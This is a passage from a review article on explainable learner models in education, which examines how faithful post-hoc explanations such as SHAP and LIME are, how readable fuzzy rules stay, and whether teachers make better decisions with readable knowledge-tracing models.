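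A model can also score well by learning about questions instead of learners. If 95% of learners get a question right, predicting "right" every time will usually succeed. *Towards responsible AI for education* (Hooshyar, Šír and colleagues, 2025) reports that three mainstream deep models performed substantially worse when Cui and others tested them on test sets resampled to balance right and wrong answers. Padi and colleagues' trees fit this pattern, since problem difficulty was their most important measurement on both data sets. In the 2012 records, removing the two difficulty measurements lowered AUC more (by 0.056) than removing all four measurements of the learner's earlier results (by 0.044).

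AUC also depends only on the order of the predictions. If a developer halved every probability, the AUC would stay the same, but no learner would reach a mastery threshold of 0.95. A system that uses thresholds needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that learners with an estimate of 0.8 answer correctly about 80% of the time. Padi and colleagues measured the average mismatch, called calibration error. In the 2012 records it was 0.0023 for the full set of trees, 0.0089 for DKT and 0.0236 for AKT. All three errors are small, though AKT's was about ten times that of the trees.

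Hooshyar and colleagues add that AUC does not reflect when errors happen or whether the estimates fluctuate. A network could give a learner 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7 after three similar answers and still have a good average score. An error near the beginning of a course may do more harm than a later one, because the system bases later choices on it. Padi and colleagues tested their models on new students from the same platform and period, so their figures may not hold for next year's class.

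### Testing explanations by stability and removal

Nobody can check directly whether an explanation is faithful when the model is too complex to follow, so researchers use indirect tests. One is a test of stability, in which they repeat the whole procedure and see whether the explanation stays the same. Padi and colleagues trained their trees fifteen times on each data set, with different samples of students. Each time, they ranked the thirteen measurements by the average size of their Shapley values, the contributions described earlier. The rankings hardly changed. The average rank correlation between runs was at least 0.99, where 1 means the same order. Two ways of filling in left-out measurements also gave nearly the same order, though not the same sizes.

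Although unstable explanations are a bad sign, a method can be stable without being faithful to the model. For example, a method that always listed the same five measurements, whatever the model did, would be perfectly stable. The samples of students also overlapped, which makes agreement between their results somewhat more likely.

A stronger test is to remove the measurements that the explanation ranks highest, retrain the model and check how far its accuracy falls. If the explanation has identified the measurements that matter, accuracy should fall more than it does after removing measurements at random. Without retraining, accuracy could fall just because the blanked inputs are unlike any the model was trained on.

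Padi and colleagues ran this test on the Shapley ranking and on two simpler ones. "Split gain" is how much each measurement reduced the trees' errors during training. "Permutation importance" is how much shuffling one measurement's values among the answers reduces accuracy. The table shows the AUC on the 2012 records after removal, starting from 0.777. A lower AUC means that the removed measurements were more important.

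| Measurements removed | Shapley ranking | Split gain | Permutation importance | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.757 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.586 | 0.708 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.688 |

The Shapley ranking beat random choice at every step on both data sets. But the simpler rankings did about as well, and permutation importance did clearly better when seven measurements were removed. Padi and colleagues therefore claim only that a reasonable ranking is faithful in this sense and that Shapley values have no special advantage.

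The test can also make an important measurement look unimportant. Retraining creates a new model, so the fall in the model's accuracy depends on how well the other measurements can replace the missing one. If the original model relied heavily on the learner's accuracy over the last ten questions, a retrained model could use the learner's overall accuracy instead and predict almost as well.

The removal test did prove useful for finding mistakes, because its failure led Padi and colleagues to an error in how they measured the difficulty of a skill. They had at first taken the average result on that skill, leaving out the answer the model had to predict. Leaving out a right answer lowers the average slightly and leaving out a wrong one raises it, so the trees could work out the answer from the average. They memorised this pattern in training, and on new students the AUC fell from about 0.77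 to about 0.63.

Both tests concern a single ranking for thousands of students, but a facilitator sees an explanation for one student. Saqr and López-Pernas (2024) argue in *Why explainable AI may not be enough* that explanations in education describe an average, which may suit most students but misses the differences between them. A ranking that puts problem difficulty first could be right overall but wrong for a learner whose estimate depended on long gaps between sessions. Padi and colleagues did not test whether their explanations of individual students were stable or faithful, and they consider such tests the most important remaining work.

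### Comparing explanations with rules taken from the network

Hooshyar and Yang (2024) tested this more directly, using neural networks that predicted learners' computational thinking in an educational game. Hooshyar and colleagues report that the pair extracted rules from a network that combined learned weights with expert knowledge, then built a model that followed those rules. They explained that model with several post-hoc methods, including SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME. Since they knew the rules, they could compare each explanation with what the model did. The explanations often gave credit to less relevant measurements and distorted or left out others.

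LIME makes slightly altered copies of one learner's record, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results, counting closer copies more heavily. The weights in that formula are the explanation, and they depend on how far the copies stray from the original. In the four-rule model, a learner with an accuracy of 0.7 and one hint per problem gains about 0.12 when accuracy rises to 0.8, and nothing from any further rise. If the copies stay close to 0.7, the weight on accuracy will be large. If they range up to 1, it will be smaller, although the rules have not changed.

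*Towards Responsible and Trustworthy Educational Data Mining* (2025) describes the 2024 findings as "major inconsistencies in reliability and fidelity". Those findings do not contradict the results for boosted trees. A program can calculate Shapley values exactly for trees, but it usually has to estimate them from samples for neural networks. The removal test also shows only whether the ranking picks out useful measurements, so an explanation can pass it while misstating how the model combines them.

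Hooshyar and Yang took the extracted rules as ground truth, so their conclusion applies to the original network only as far as the rules reproduce it. Hooshyar also leads the group whose 2025 paper recommends combining neural networks with explicit rules as the remedy, so a test by researchers without a preferred alternative would be stronger evidence.

### Methods that disagree about the same model

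Swamy and colleagues did not know the true reasons for their networks' predictions, so they asked whether different methods at least gave the same reasons. They took 100 students from each of five courses, half of whom had passed, and explained each student's prediction with five methods: LIME, two versions of SHAP, the counterfactual method DiCE, and CEM, which looks for what has to stay absent for the prediction to hold.

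In the first of the five courses, LIME concentrated on a few measurements from the second half of the course, such as how many videos a student replayed. CEM also picked out behaviour in the first week, such as the share of videos watched. The two versions of SHAP agreed closely, as they should, and DiCE was fairly close to both. Across all five courses, explanations from the same method for different courses were more alike than explanations from different methods for the same course. An instructor who switched methods could therefore get a different account of why students fail, even if the students and the model stayed the same.

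This does not show that any of the methods is unfaithful. LIME estimates how small changes to the input affect the prediction, SHAP divides the difference between the prediction and a reference value among the features, and CEM looks for features that must stay absent for the prediction to hold. Their results could therefore all be correct answers to different questions. A dashboard that labels any of these results "the most important factors" is misleading.

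Swamy and colleagues also compared the explanations with what the instructor of a signal-processing course knew about its structure. Week 5 built on weeks 3 and 4, so a model predicting the week 5 assignment should probably rely on work in week 4. LIME, SHAP and CEM all partly found this link. Week 9 built on weeks 5 and 6, but LIME missed that link, and SHAP and CEM showed only faint signs of it. The network itself may not have used the link, because its data covered how students had studied in earlier weeks but not how well they had done.

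When explanation methods disagree, experienced teachers cannot determine which one is faithful, because they can judge whether an explanation is plausible for a student but cannot see whether the network used it. Teachers may also disagree with each other. *Trusting the Explainers* (2022) describes interviews with 26 university educators, who saw explanations from LIME and SHAP in random order without knowing which was which. The researchers added a third explanation as a control, because educators might otherwise choose LIME or SHAP merely as the better of two bad options. The educators did not uniformly trust any one method.

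Pinto, Paquette and Bosch (2024) cite fundamental problems with post-hoc methods and propose making the inner workings of complex learner models readable, which is also the aim of RegKT and DIKT. Casalino, Castellano and Zaza (2025), in *Evolving fuzzy classification for human-centered explainable learning analytics in virtual environments*, kept using fuzzy models, and the experts they asked to judge the explanations found them generally informative and useful. *Trustworthy Intelligent Education* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists both original complaints, that readable models often predict less well and that post-hoc explanations may not reflect the model's reasoning. On the ASSISTments records, at least, the difference in prediction is two or three pairs of answers in a hundred.

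## Whether rules learned from data stay readable

Losing a little accuracy for a readable model is worthwhile only if people can read it. The four-rule example is easy to read, but it uses just two measurements, and a person wrote its rules. A working tutor records far more about each learner, and designers with thousands of records usually want to learn the rules from them. Adding measurements makes the rules longer or more numerous. Training can also change what the words in the rules mean.

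### How rules multiply

If every measurement has two labels and the program writes a rule for every combination, each added measurement doubles the number of rules. Two measurements give four rules and ten give 1,024. A tutor described below has 142 measurements, which would give a 43-digit number of rules.

Designers can avoid this by writing rules only for combinations that occur in the records. The rules then cannot outnumber the records, but each rule still has one condition for every measurement, and a rule with 142 conditions is too long for anyone to take in.

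When rules are long, a model that appears to blend many of them may also be using only one for each learner. A rule's firing strength is usually the product of the degrees to which its conditions hold, so a rule whose 142 conditions all hold to degree 0.9 has a strength of about 0.0000003. Normalisation scales such tiny numbers up but exaggerates small differences. Suppose two rules have 30 conditions each, and a learner meets every condition of the first to degree 0.9 and every condition of the second to degree 0.8. The two rules describe the learner almost equally well, but the first gets 97% of their combined weight.

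### From a deep network to 51 rules

Researchers at North Carolina State University have used fuzzy rules learned from data with real students, in a web-based tutor that teaches ten principles of probability. Their models take 142 features of the student's record, such as the percentage of correct steps and the average time per step, and choose the next teaching action without estimating what the student knows. A facilitator who read the rules would learn why the tutor showed a worked example, but not how well the student understands Bayes' theorem. Learner models use the same kind of evidence, though, and keeping the rules readable is just as hard here.

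In *Leveraging Fuzzy Logic Towards More Explainable Reinforcement Learning-Induced Pedagogical Policies* (2023), Hostetter, Abdelshiheed and colleagues turned a deep network into fuzzy rules. They first trained the network on the records of 1,307 students from seven semesters. It estimated a student's eventual learning gain (the share of the possible improvement from pre-test to post-test) for each of three actions: solving the next problem alone, studying a worked example, or completing a "faded" example with the tutor.

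Deep networks do not convert well into rules of this kind, so the researchers trained a much smaller network, with a single hidden layer, to imitate the deep one's choices. They tried two to ten units in that layer and chose six. The smaller network reproduced about 86.7% of the deep network's behaviour.

They then converted the small network into rules with a lossless method. Each of the six hidden units gets two labels, "present" and "absent", and each combination of labels gets a rule, for a total of 2⁶ = 64 rules. The copy had to be small because 20 hidden units would have produced more than a million rules. After a sensitivity analysis, the researchers kept 51 of the 64.

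The sample rule they print recommends a faded example. Its six conditions are of the form "x1 is absent" and "x3 is present". Each x is an unnamed hidden unit that computes its own weighted sum of all 142 features. To find out what x3 stands for, a teacher would have to study 142 weights, and 852 for the whole rule. The researchers had hoped for rules "each with a clear linguistic meaning", but only the sentence structure of these rules is clear.

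They also looked for patterns in how strongly students matched each combination of units over time. Among students who learned more than the median under the fuzzy rules, an adequate match with combination 5 tended to lead to an adequate match with combination 6 at the seventh step or later. These patterns may help a researcher compare groups, but a teacher still could not tell from them what those students were doing.

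The 64 rules describe the small network exactly, but they would misdescribe about 13% of the deep network's behaviour. That matters only if someone uses them to explain the deep network, because the tutor in the trial followed the rules rather than the deep network.

In the trial, the researchers randomly assigned 196 computer science students to three groups, in which the fuzzy rules, an expert-designed policy or the students themselves chose the next activity. They analysed the results of 170 students, excluding those who did not finish or had a perfect pre-test score.

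| Who chose the activity | Students analysed | Post-test, adjusted for pre-test | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 50 | Highest | Highest |
| Expert policy | 66 | Significantly lower than with the rules (p = 0.021) | Not significantly different from the rules (p = 0.178) |
| Student | 54 | Significantly lower than with the rules (p < 0.001) | Significantly lower than with the rules (p = 0.008) |

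The rules clearly did better than the students' own choices, but their advantage over the experts depends on the measure. The trial had no group taught by the original deep network, so it cannot show whether converting the network into rules made the teaching worse.

### Cutting conditions

Two years later, in *Human-Readable Neuro-Fuzzy Networks from Frequent Yet Discernible Patterns in Reward-Based Environments*, the team (Hostetter, Saha and colleagues, 2025) started from the original features instead of hidden units. Their program reads through the records and adds a fuzzy set whenever a value fits none of the existing sets well enough. It then groups similar records and writes one rule for each group, using the best-fitting label for each feature. In the team's earlier version of this method, every rule kept all 142 conditions.

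The new method decides which conditions to cut by scoring each label. The score multiplies how often the label applies, measured as the sum of its membership degrees over all the records, by how distinctive it is. A label that appears in many rules, alongside many other labels, is less distinctive because it does little to tell the rules apart. The program sorts the scores and cuts every label below the point where the sorted curve bends.

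The researchers demonstrate this on eight records of a cart that balances a pole. The records produce seven rules with four conditions each, drawn from 11 labels. The cut leaves five labels and two rules. One rule is deleted because it has lost all its conditions, and four more because their remaining conditions repeat part of a longer rule. Deleting these four rules is debatable, because a rule with fewer conditions applies to more cases, and the longer rule can cover some of those cases only weakly.

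The cut also does not depend on what happened to the students afterwards. If very few students ask for many hints, the label MANY gets a low frequency score and may disappear, even if those students most need a different approach. A facilitator therefore cannot conclude that hints do not matter because a rule has no condition about them.

Another approach is to keep the deep network and extract rules from it. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces a method for this called ECLAIRE. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's answer from the numbers in that layer. These rules then have to be translated into rules about the original measurements. Earlier methods translated each condition in a rule's IF part separately and then combined the translations. A rule with three conditions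 and four translations of each gives 4³ = 64 combinations, and the number grows quickly in deeper networks. ECLAIRE avoids this growth by learning when the whole IF part is true in terms of the original measurements.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues judged the extracted rules by fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules and the network give the same answer, and by comprehensibility, which they measured as the number of rules and their average length. Hostetter, Saha and colleagues used the same kind of count to compare ECLAIRE with their own two methods. The last column of the table multiplies their average number of rules by the average rule length.

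| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Conditions in total, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier neuro-fuzzy method | 269.8 | 142 | 38,300 |
| Neuro-fuzzy method with cutting | 286.8 | 9.7 | 2,800 |
| ECLAIRE | 2.1 | 330.8 | 700 |

Cutting reduced the total length about fourteenfold, but reading the remaining 2,800 conditions at five seconds each would still take almost four hours. Any of the rules may contribute to a decision.

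The researchers conclude that their fuzzy rules are far more readable than ECLAIRE's because each has far fewer conditions. This comparison depends on what counts as one rule. In the original work on ECLAIRE, a rule is one group of conditions joined by AND, but here the ECLAIRE rules contain many such groups joined by OR. The researchers print two groups from the shortest ECLAIRE rule, with six and five conditions. If each group counted as a rule, ECLAIRE would have many more rules, possibly shorter than the fuzzy ones.

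The fuzzy rules look more readable in the printed examples. One applies to a student who has few hints, performs at an average level and often answers correctly on De Morgan's law, and a teacher could picture this student. One of the ECLAIRE groups requires, among other things, that feature s6 be above 0.956 and no higher than 0.962. Replacing "s6" with the feature's name would help, but no teacher could explain why such a narrow band should matter. However, the fuzzy example makes those rules look simpler than they usually are, since it has three conditions and the average is nearly ten.

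In the trial, the researchers randomly assigned 225 students to one of four policies and analysed 173 of them: 39 taught by the shortened rules, 38 by the long rules, 44 by a deep network and 52 by the ECLAIRE rules. All four policies came from the records of 2,421 earlier students. Learning did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.924). The students taught by the shortened rules finished training 0.64 to 0.72 hours (about 40 minutes) sooner than the other groups.

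This is good evidence that a tutor can use much shorter rules without any obvious loss of learning. With groups this small, the trial could have missed a modest difference, and without a non-adaptive group it can't show whether any of the four policies helped. The published comparison of pre-test scores repeats the figures from the 2023 trial to the third decimal, probably by mistake, but the analysis adjusted for pre-test scores anyway. The time saved does not show that the rules were readable, because it came from the activities the policy chose, and the shortened model also differed from the long one in how training adjusted its fuzzy sets.

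Hostetter, Saha and colleagues measured readability only by counting conditions. They did not ask anyone to read the rules, for example by giving teachers a student's record and asking them to predict the tutor's next action.

### When a label changes its meaning

A short rule can still mislead if training has moved its fuzzy sets. In the example model, accuracy starts to count as HIGH at 0.4 and counts fully at 0.8. Suppose training moves these points to 0.1 and 0.3. The rule still reads "IF accuracy is HIGH and hints are FEW, THEN the estimate is 0.9", but accuracy now counts as fully HIGH for a learner who gets only three answers in ten right. If this learner requests one hint per problem, the change raises the estimate from 0.325 to 0.80. That is above a mastery threshold of 0.7 and equal to the estimate for a learner with perfect accuracy and the same hint use.

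Training could move the points this way for a good reason. If the exercises are very hard, the later test scores may differ mainly between learners who got almost nothing right and everyone else. The new points would fit those scores better, and the model might predict better as a result. But the label HIGH now means something like "not close to zero", and a facilitator who reads it in the ordinary sense will think a struggling learner has been doing well.

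Designers can limit how far the sets move. Hostetter, Saha and colleagues build several such constraints into their method or name them as requirements:

- The sets must still leave no gaps (the coverage requirement, or ε-completeness), or the normalisation step could divide by zero.
- Neighbouring sets must stay far enough apart to have different meanings.
- Sets must stay within the range of values that the measurement normally takes.
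- A word must have the same meaning in every rule, so that HIGH accuracy is one set for the whole model.
- The firing strengths of the rules must stay close to what they were before the sets moved. The researchers found that without this constraint the model often performed badly or failed to learn.

The moved version of HIGH satisfies all of these except the last. LOW is still the complement of HIGH, so there is no gap, both points lie between 0 and 1, and the word means the same in both rules that use it. The change is visible only in the firing strengths. For the learner with three right answers in ten and one hint, the strength of the rule for HIGH and FEW rises from 0 to 0.75. Coverage and distinctness alone therefore do not ensure that a word keeps its ordinary meaning. A designer can also fix the points by hand, which loses some accuracy, or show them beside the label, as in "HIGH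 (from 10%, full at 30%)".

When a program creates the sets from data, they have no names, so a person has to name them afterwards by looking at the curves. The names can mislead even in a small example. In the cart demonstration, the researchers call a set of speeds centred on 0.56 "fast (positive)". The program had also found a set centred on 1.14, about twice as fast, but the cut removed it. The name makes sense only among the remaining sets, and a reader of the finished rules would not know that a faster one had existed.

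### Measuring how readable fuzzy rules are

Researchers have proposed several measures of how interpretable a fuzzy model is, besides the number and length of its rules. *HyperANFIS* (Pei, Su and colleagues, 2026) used three of them to compare an ordinary ANFIS with its own variant. Both models diagnosed breast tumours from 30 measurements of cell nuclei.

| Measure | What it describes | Ordinary ANFIS | HyperANFIS |
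|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant coverage | Share of cases in which the most used rule is the strongest | 43% | 26% |
| Overlap | How similar the rules' firing strengths are across cases, where 0 means they never fire together | 0.006 | 0.432 |
| Effective number of active rules | How many rules share the weight in an average case | 1.14 | 6.67 |

In the ordinary ANFIS, one rule decided almost every case alone, much as the arithmetic of long rules suggests. Pei and colleagues regard this as a defect, because fuzzy rules are meant to combine evidence by degrees. But a facilitator who wants to know why a learner got a certain estimate would find one rule easier to read than seven. There is no agreement on whether a model is more interpretable when more or fewer rules decide each case, so a better score on this measure does not show that anyone understands the model better.

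The measure can also improve while the rules become more misleading. By the usual entropy-based formula, the example learner with 70% accuracy and one hint has 3.1 active rules out of four. After HIGH moves to between 0.1 and 0.3, the same learner has only 1.8. By this count the model is now easier to follow for that learner, even though HIGH no longer has its ordinary meaning.

Pei and colleagues also shorten the rules for display, showing three or four conditions per rule in their table, although the omitted conditions still affect the result. The full rule measures how far a case lies from one central point in a curved space, rather than checking each condition separately, and the printed labels describe that point. A reader cannot calculate the rule's firing strength from a phrase such as "mean radius is LOW". The printed rule is in effect a post-hoc explanation of the full one, and its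 faithfulness needs testing like that of any other such explanation.

None of these measures shows whether training again would produce the same rules. Tato and Nkambou's *Constrained Multimodal Neural Networks for Interpretable Adaptation Rule Extraction in Game-Based Learning* reports results from repeated training, which is rare. Their game, LesDilemmes, teaches moral reasoning through characters who argue at five levels. They trained a small network on 261 observations from 29 players aged 8 to 18, and allowed no negative weights so that a larger weight would always mean more influence. In three of the training runs, the weight on a player's evaluation of the level 5 character was 0.920, 0.369 and 0.000. In the last of these, nearly all the weight fell on the level 3 character.

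Tato and Nkambou averaged 20 runs and concluded that levels 2 and 5 mattered most, so the adapted game makes players visit both characters. They call the resulting rules globally stable. The average may vary less than the single runs, but it does not describe any one of the 20 networks, and a designer who had trained the network only once might have written a different rule. Players of the adapted game improved more than players of the original version (0.79 against 0.33, p = 0.058), but they had started lower and both groups ended at about 2.5, so the results do not establish whether the rule is right.

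### Readable rules about learning styles

Even a short, stable rule with well-chosen words can be useless if its conclusion is about something that does not help in teaching. Several fuzzy tutors have this problem because they classify students by learning style. The usual reason is the matching hypothesis, the idea that students learn more when teaching suits their style, for instance when visual learners get diagrams and verbal learners get text.

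The evidence for matching teaching to students' learning styles is weak. *Is it really a neuromyth?*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 21 studies, found an average benefit of 0.31 standard deviations. However, only 26% of the learning outcomes showed the predicted pattern, in which students of at least two different styles each do better with their own kind of teaching. If everyone learns more from diagrams, there is no point in finding out who is visual. The paper concludes that the benefit is too small and too infrequent to justify widespread use, and it mentions the concern that sorting students by style may stereotype them.

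A later review by Hattie and O'Leary (2025) is more negative. According to the University of Twente's *Why is it time to move beyond Learning Styles?*, it covered 17 meta-analyses with more than 100,000 students and found that matching had virtually no effect. ABP's *From Categories to Clarity*, a summary for business psychologists, gives the effect as 0.04 standard deviations. It also reports a slight correlation between learning styles and achievement (0.24), but this accounts for less than 6% of the differences in students' achievement and does not show that matching helps.

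OSCAR, a tutor that teaches the database language SQL through conversation, is one of the most readable systems. Crockett, Latham and Whitton (2017), in *On Predicting Learning Styles in Conversational Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, derived 31 fuzzy rules for it from the behaviour of 75 students. One rule classes a student with a high score for "global" behaviour and a low score on practical questions as a global learner, someone who wants an overview before the details. The program chose the boundary between low and high for each measurement from the data, and tuned how far the two categories overlap for accuracy. "Low" and "high" therefore mean only below and above a boundary that suited the prediction.

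The rules agreed with a standard learning-styles questionnaire in 84% to 88% of cases, averaged over the two styles on each scale, compared with 61% to 65% for OSCAR's earlier method, which used one measurement at a time. Crockett and colleagues describe the rules as readable by the teacher, and the rules are short enough for a reader to find a mistake in the worked example, which lists a membership degree of 1.2 when the maximum is 1. If the figure should have been 1, the student is a global learner by 0.5 to 0.23, but if it should have been 0.12, the two styles tie at 0.5.

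But the 84% to 88% figures measure agreement with a questionnaire, not whether the classification helps anyone learn. Crockett and colleagues acknowledge that learning styles are contentious, though they cite research in which adapting to them helped students. A teacher could follow every step from a student's behaviour to the label "verbal" and replace the diagrams with text, but this most likely wouldn't help the student learn.

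*A Fuzzy-Neural Model for Personalized Learning Recommendations Grounded in Experiential Learning Theory* (Troussas, Krouska and colleagues, 2025) uses a different set of styles, from the educational theorist David Kolb, in a programming course for 100 undergraduates. Students answer 20 questions, each with one option per style. An option earns 1 point for Accommodator (learns by doing), 2 for Converger (applies ideas to practical problems), 3 for Assimilator (prefers theory) and 4 for Diverger (observes and reflects). The total, between 20 and 80, determines how strongly the student belongs to each style.

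These fuzzy sets are simple enough to check by hand, and the check finds two faults. A student who chooses the Accommodator option ten times and the Diverger option ten times scores 10 × 1 + 10 × 4 = 50. That score has full membership in the Assimilator set, a style the student never chose. A student who chooses the Accommodator option every time scores 20, which belongs to none of the four sets because the Accommodator set starts just above 20. The coverage requirement is meant to prevent such gaps.

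The four membership degrees then go into a neural network with eight hidden units, which scores six kinds of activity, such as lectures and group discussions. A teacher can therefore see how the system determined the style, but not why it recommended the activity. Troussas and colleagues report that the recommendations matched those of educational experts in 88.4% of test cases, against 81.5% for a neural network that received the questionnaire scores without fuzzy sets. They did not compare how much students learned with the different systems.

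## Whether teachers decide better with a readable model

A facilitator reads a learner model's rules to decide, for example, which task a learner should do next or whether the learner can stop. Short rules with stable labels are worth the effort only if they improve those decisions, and few researchers have checked whether they do. In November 2025 Khalid and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first study to compare the interpretability of knowledge-tracing models with human users. They ran the experiment once with a program making the decisions and once with teachers, and got different results.

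### The same lesson taught by a program and by teachers

The lesson had two skills and four tasks. Tasks 1 and 2 practised one skill each, tasks 3 and 4 practised both, and task 3 was easier than the rest. Each simulated learner began with an ability of 0 on both skills and reached mastery when both exceeded 1.5. The chance of success came from an Elo formula, like the one on Wiski but on a different scale. After a right answer the ability rose by 1 minus that chance, and after a wrong answer by half as much. The simulation did not include forgetting.

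Under these assumptions, task 4 is the best choice even though a new learner will usually fail it. If the slope of the Elo formula is 1, a new learner has a 0.27 chance on each skill in a hard task, and so succeeds at task 4 about 7% of the time. The expected gain over both skills is 0.78, compared with 0.63 for task 3 and 0.46 for task 1 or 2. A learner who failed task 4 six times in a row would have mastered both skills, which agrees with the optimum of five to six tasks that Khalid and colleagues report.

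The program picked the task that would raise the model's own estimate the most, averaged over a right and a wrong answer. Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) has no such estimate, so the program instead used the expected rise in its predicted success rates on all four tasks. In the second experiment, 12 teachers from a university research institute made the same decisions, each teaching three learners with each model. They did not know which model they were using, and the order varied.

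| Measure | BKT | PFA | DKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program: tasks until mastery | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Program: runs stopped before mastery | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| Teachers: tasks until mastery (median) | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Teachers: tasks until they stopped (median) | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Teachers: runs stopped before mastery | 16% | 5% | 3% |
| Teachers' usability rating, out of 100 | about 60 | about 60 | about 50 |

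The program did far better with Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) and performance factors analysis (PFA) than with DKT, even though DKT predicted slightly more test answers correctly than BKT (71.9% against 70.4%). BKT and PFA helped because they give an explicit estimate for each skill, which the program could put into a formula. But a program can use an estimate without understanding it, so this result does not show what a person gains from a readable model.

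The teachers preferred the readable models, BKT and PFA, to DKT. They rated BKT significantly more usable and felt they understood it better, a large difference of 0.84 standard deviations on that part of a trust questionnaire. They also gave PFA higher trust scores. Yet their learners reached mastery no sooner with either readable model than with DKT. Learners took slightly longer with BKT than with DKT (p = 0.047), but Khalid and colleagues used a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.09, which is not significant by the usual standard.

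The teachers also compensated for the weakest model, DKT. They brought a learner to mastery in 7 tasks, while the program needed 14 with the same model. They could see which skill each task practised and how the learner had done so far, which was evidently enough for them to choose well without good advice from the model.

### Three explanations for the missing benefit

All three screens showed the predicted chance of success on every task. The only difference was that the BKT and PFA screens also had a graph of the learner's estimated ability on each skill, while the DKT screen did not. Khalid and colleagues offer three reasons why the graph might not have helped.

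The teachers may have been overloaded, since they took significantly longer over each decision when they had a graph. But the differences were slight, with every median just under 7.5 seconds, and people who feel overloaded by a screen don't usually rate it as more usable. Such short times also suggest that many of the teachers did not study the graph for long.

Teachers may also have trusted the graphs too much. This fits the stopping decisions fairly well, since BKT's curves tended to be too optimistic and teachers stopped too early most often with BKT. The program, which followed BKT completely, never stopped too early, but its stopping rule used the predicted success rates and not the curve. The numbers are small, however. Each model had 36 runs, so 16% is about six runs and 3% is one. Overtrust does not explain the choice of tasks well, because the program relied entirely on BKT's numbers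 and reached mastery in six tasks. Teachers who trusted whatever they saw should also have done worst with DKT.

The third explanation, that teachers misread the graphs, fits the task choices best. With BKT and PFA, teachers more often chose tasks 1 and 2, which each practise a single skill. With DKT, they chose task 4, which covers both skills, much more often. A teacher who sees a graph with one curve per skill may look for the lower curve and assign the task for that skill, while a teacher without a graph may notice that task 4 covers both.

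"Misreading" may be the wrong word for this. A teacher could read the graph correctly, see that skill 1 lagged behind, and still choose the wrong task, because the graph shows what the learner can do now and the choice depends on how much each task would teach. Khalid and colleagues measured only how well the teachers felt they understood the graph, so their data cannot show whether teachers misread it or read it correctly and still chose the wrong task.

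### What the simulated lesson left out

Khalid and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their experiment. The 12 teachers all worked at a university and had relatively little teaching experience. Usability ratings were low even for the preferred models, so a better interface might have changed the result, as might a different number of tasks or another rule for how learners improve. In a real class, few teachers would set a task that a learner fails 93% of the time, for good reasons such as the risk that the learner gives up.

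The invented subject may matter more than any of these. The teachers taught space-travel skills to camels, so that nobody could draw on knowledge of a real subject. This isolates the model's effect but also removes the main reason for a facilitator to want an explanation. A teacher who knows that a learner's brother did last night's exercises, or that a fractions question was badly worded, can combine that knowledge with an explanation of how the model reached its estimate. The teachers in the experiment knew only what the screen showed about each learner, so they had no grounds to say that the model was wrong about someone.

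The experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that readable models improve teaching decisions, but does not refute it. It is much better evidence about ratings, because the same people rated and used the models, and their ratings did not match their results.

### Ratings and decisions as evidence

Most of the evidence for fuzzy rules comes from ratings. Casalino and colleagues (2025) group Open University students by their activity in successive periods of a course, even when only some students' final results are known. Their program turns each group's prototype, a typical record at its centre, into an IF-THEN rule, and charts show how the rules change from one period to the next. Experts rated the explanations generally favourably for clarity, usefulness and accuracy. Casalino, Castellano and colleagues had already written of an earlier version, in *A Human-centric Approach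 to Explain Evolving Data* (2024), that stakeholders would find the fuzzy terms easy to understand.

An expert who calls a rule clear is reporting an impression, and the procedure can't show whether that impression is mistaken. Decisions can be checked against what happens to students. If a course team uses a rule to choose 20 students for extra help, someone can later count how many of them needed it and how many others who needed it were missed. The experts also judged the explanations without a particular student in mind, whereas a tutor would weigh the rule against everything else known about the student.

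Several other studies since 2024 collected teachers' opinions of explanations:

- For *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts* (2024), 56 teachers compared explanations of predictions about four students. They preferred those from the paper's own model to those from two other models that are interpretable by design, and found them more useful, trustworthy, actionable and concise.
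- *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers’ Trust and Acceptance* reports that among 41 working chemistry teachers, those who understood the explanations better also trusted the system more and were readier to accept its recommendations. Explanations in terms of the subject were easier to understand than explanations in terms of data.
- In *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (2025), 12 people with university teaching experience filled in questionnaires about a dashboard of PFA estimates, which had no explanations, explanations by teachers or explanations by a language model.

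The chemistry result shows why acceptance is a poor measure of how well teachers decide. Teachers who accept more recommendations do better if the recommendations are right and worse if they are wrong. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) suggested that trust and preference may be poor predictors of how well people perform with AI decision support. They did not dismiss such ratings, which may predict whether people will pay attention to an explanation. For example, a facilitator who finds the rules tedious may not read them.

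### Beginners judging real students' answers

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, studied decisions closer to those made in a real classroom. They asked 21 trainee teachers in China to judge how well high-school students had mastered particular mathematical skills. All the trainees first worked without a tool, then judged new students in three groups of seven. One group again had no tool, and another had statistics such as the difficulty of each question and the class average. The third had those statistics plus explanations of a neural model that estimated each student's mastery.

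Trainees had two kinds of explanation. They could change a student's answers and see how the estimate of mastery changed. In one example, a student who got only question 1 of three right had an estimated mastery of 40%, but with only question 2 right it would have been 34%, so question 1 counted for more. Trainees could also enter their own estimate of the student's mastery and see the answers that a student at that level would most likely have given.

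The average error of the group with explanations fell by 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.009). It fell by 0.033 in the group with statistics and by 0.013 in the group with no tool, but neither drop was significant. The improvements did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.46 for explanations against no tool), though with seven people in each group, only a very large difference would have been significant. All the trainees had also explored the full system between the two rounds, which may have helped those who then worked without it.

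The way the study measured error is a larger problem. Nobody can observe mastery directly, so the researchers compared the trainees' judgements with estimates from the same type of neural model, based on more answers (about 25 per student and skill). They checked that these estimates correlated with the share of correct answers. But trainees who moved their judgements towards what the system displayed would probably have come closer to the benchmark anyway, so the improvement may reflect better judgement or greater deference to the system.

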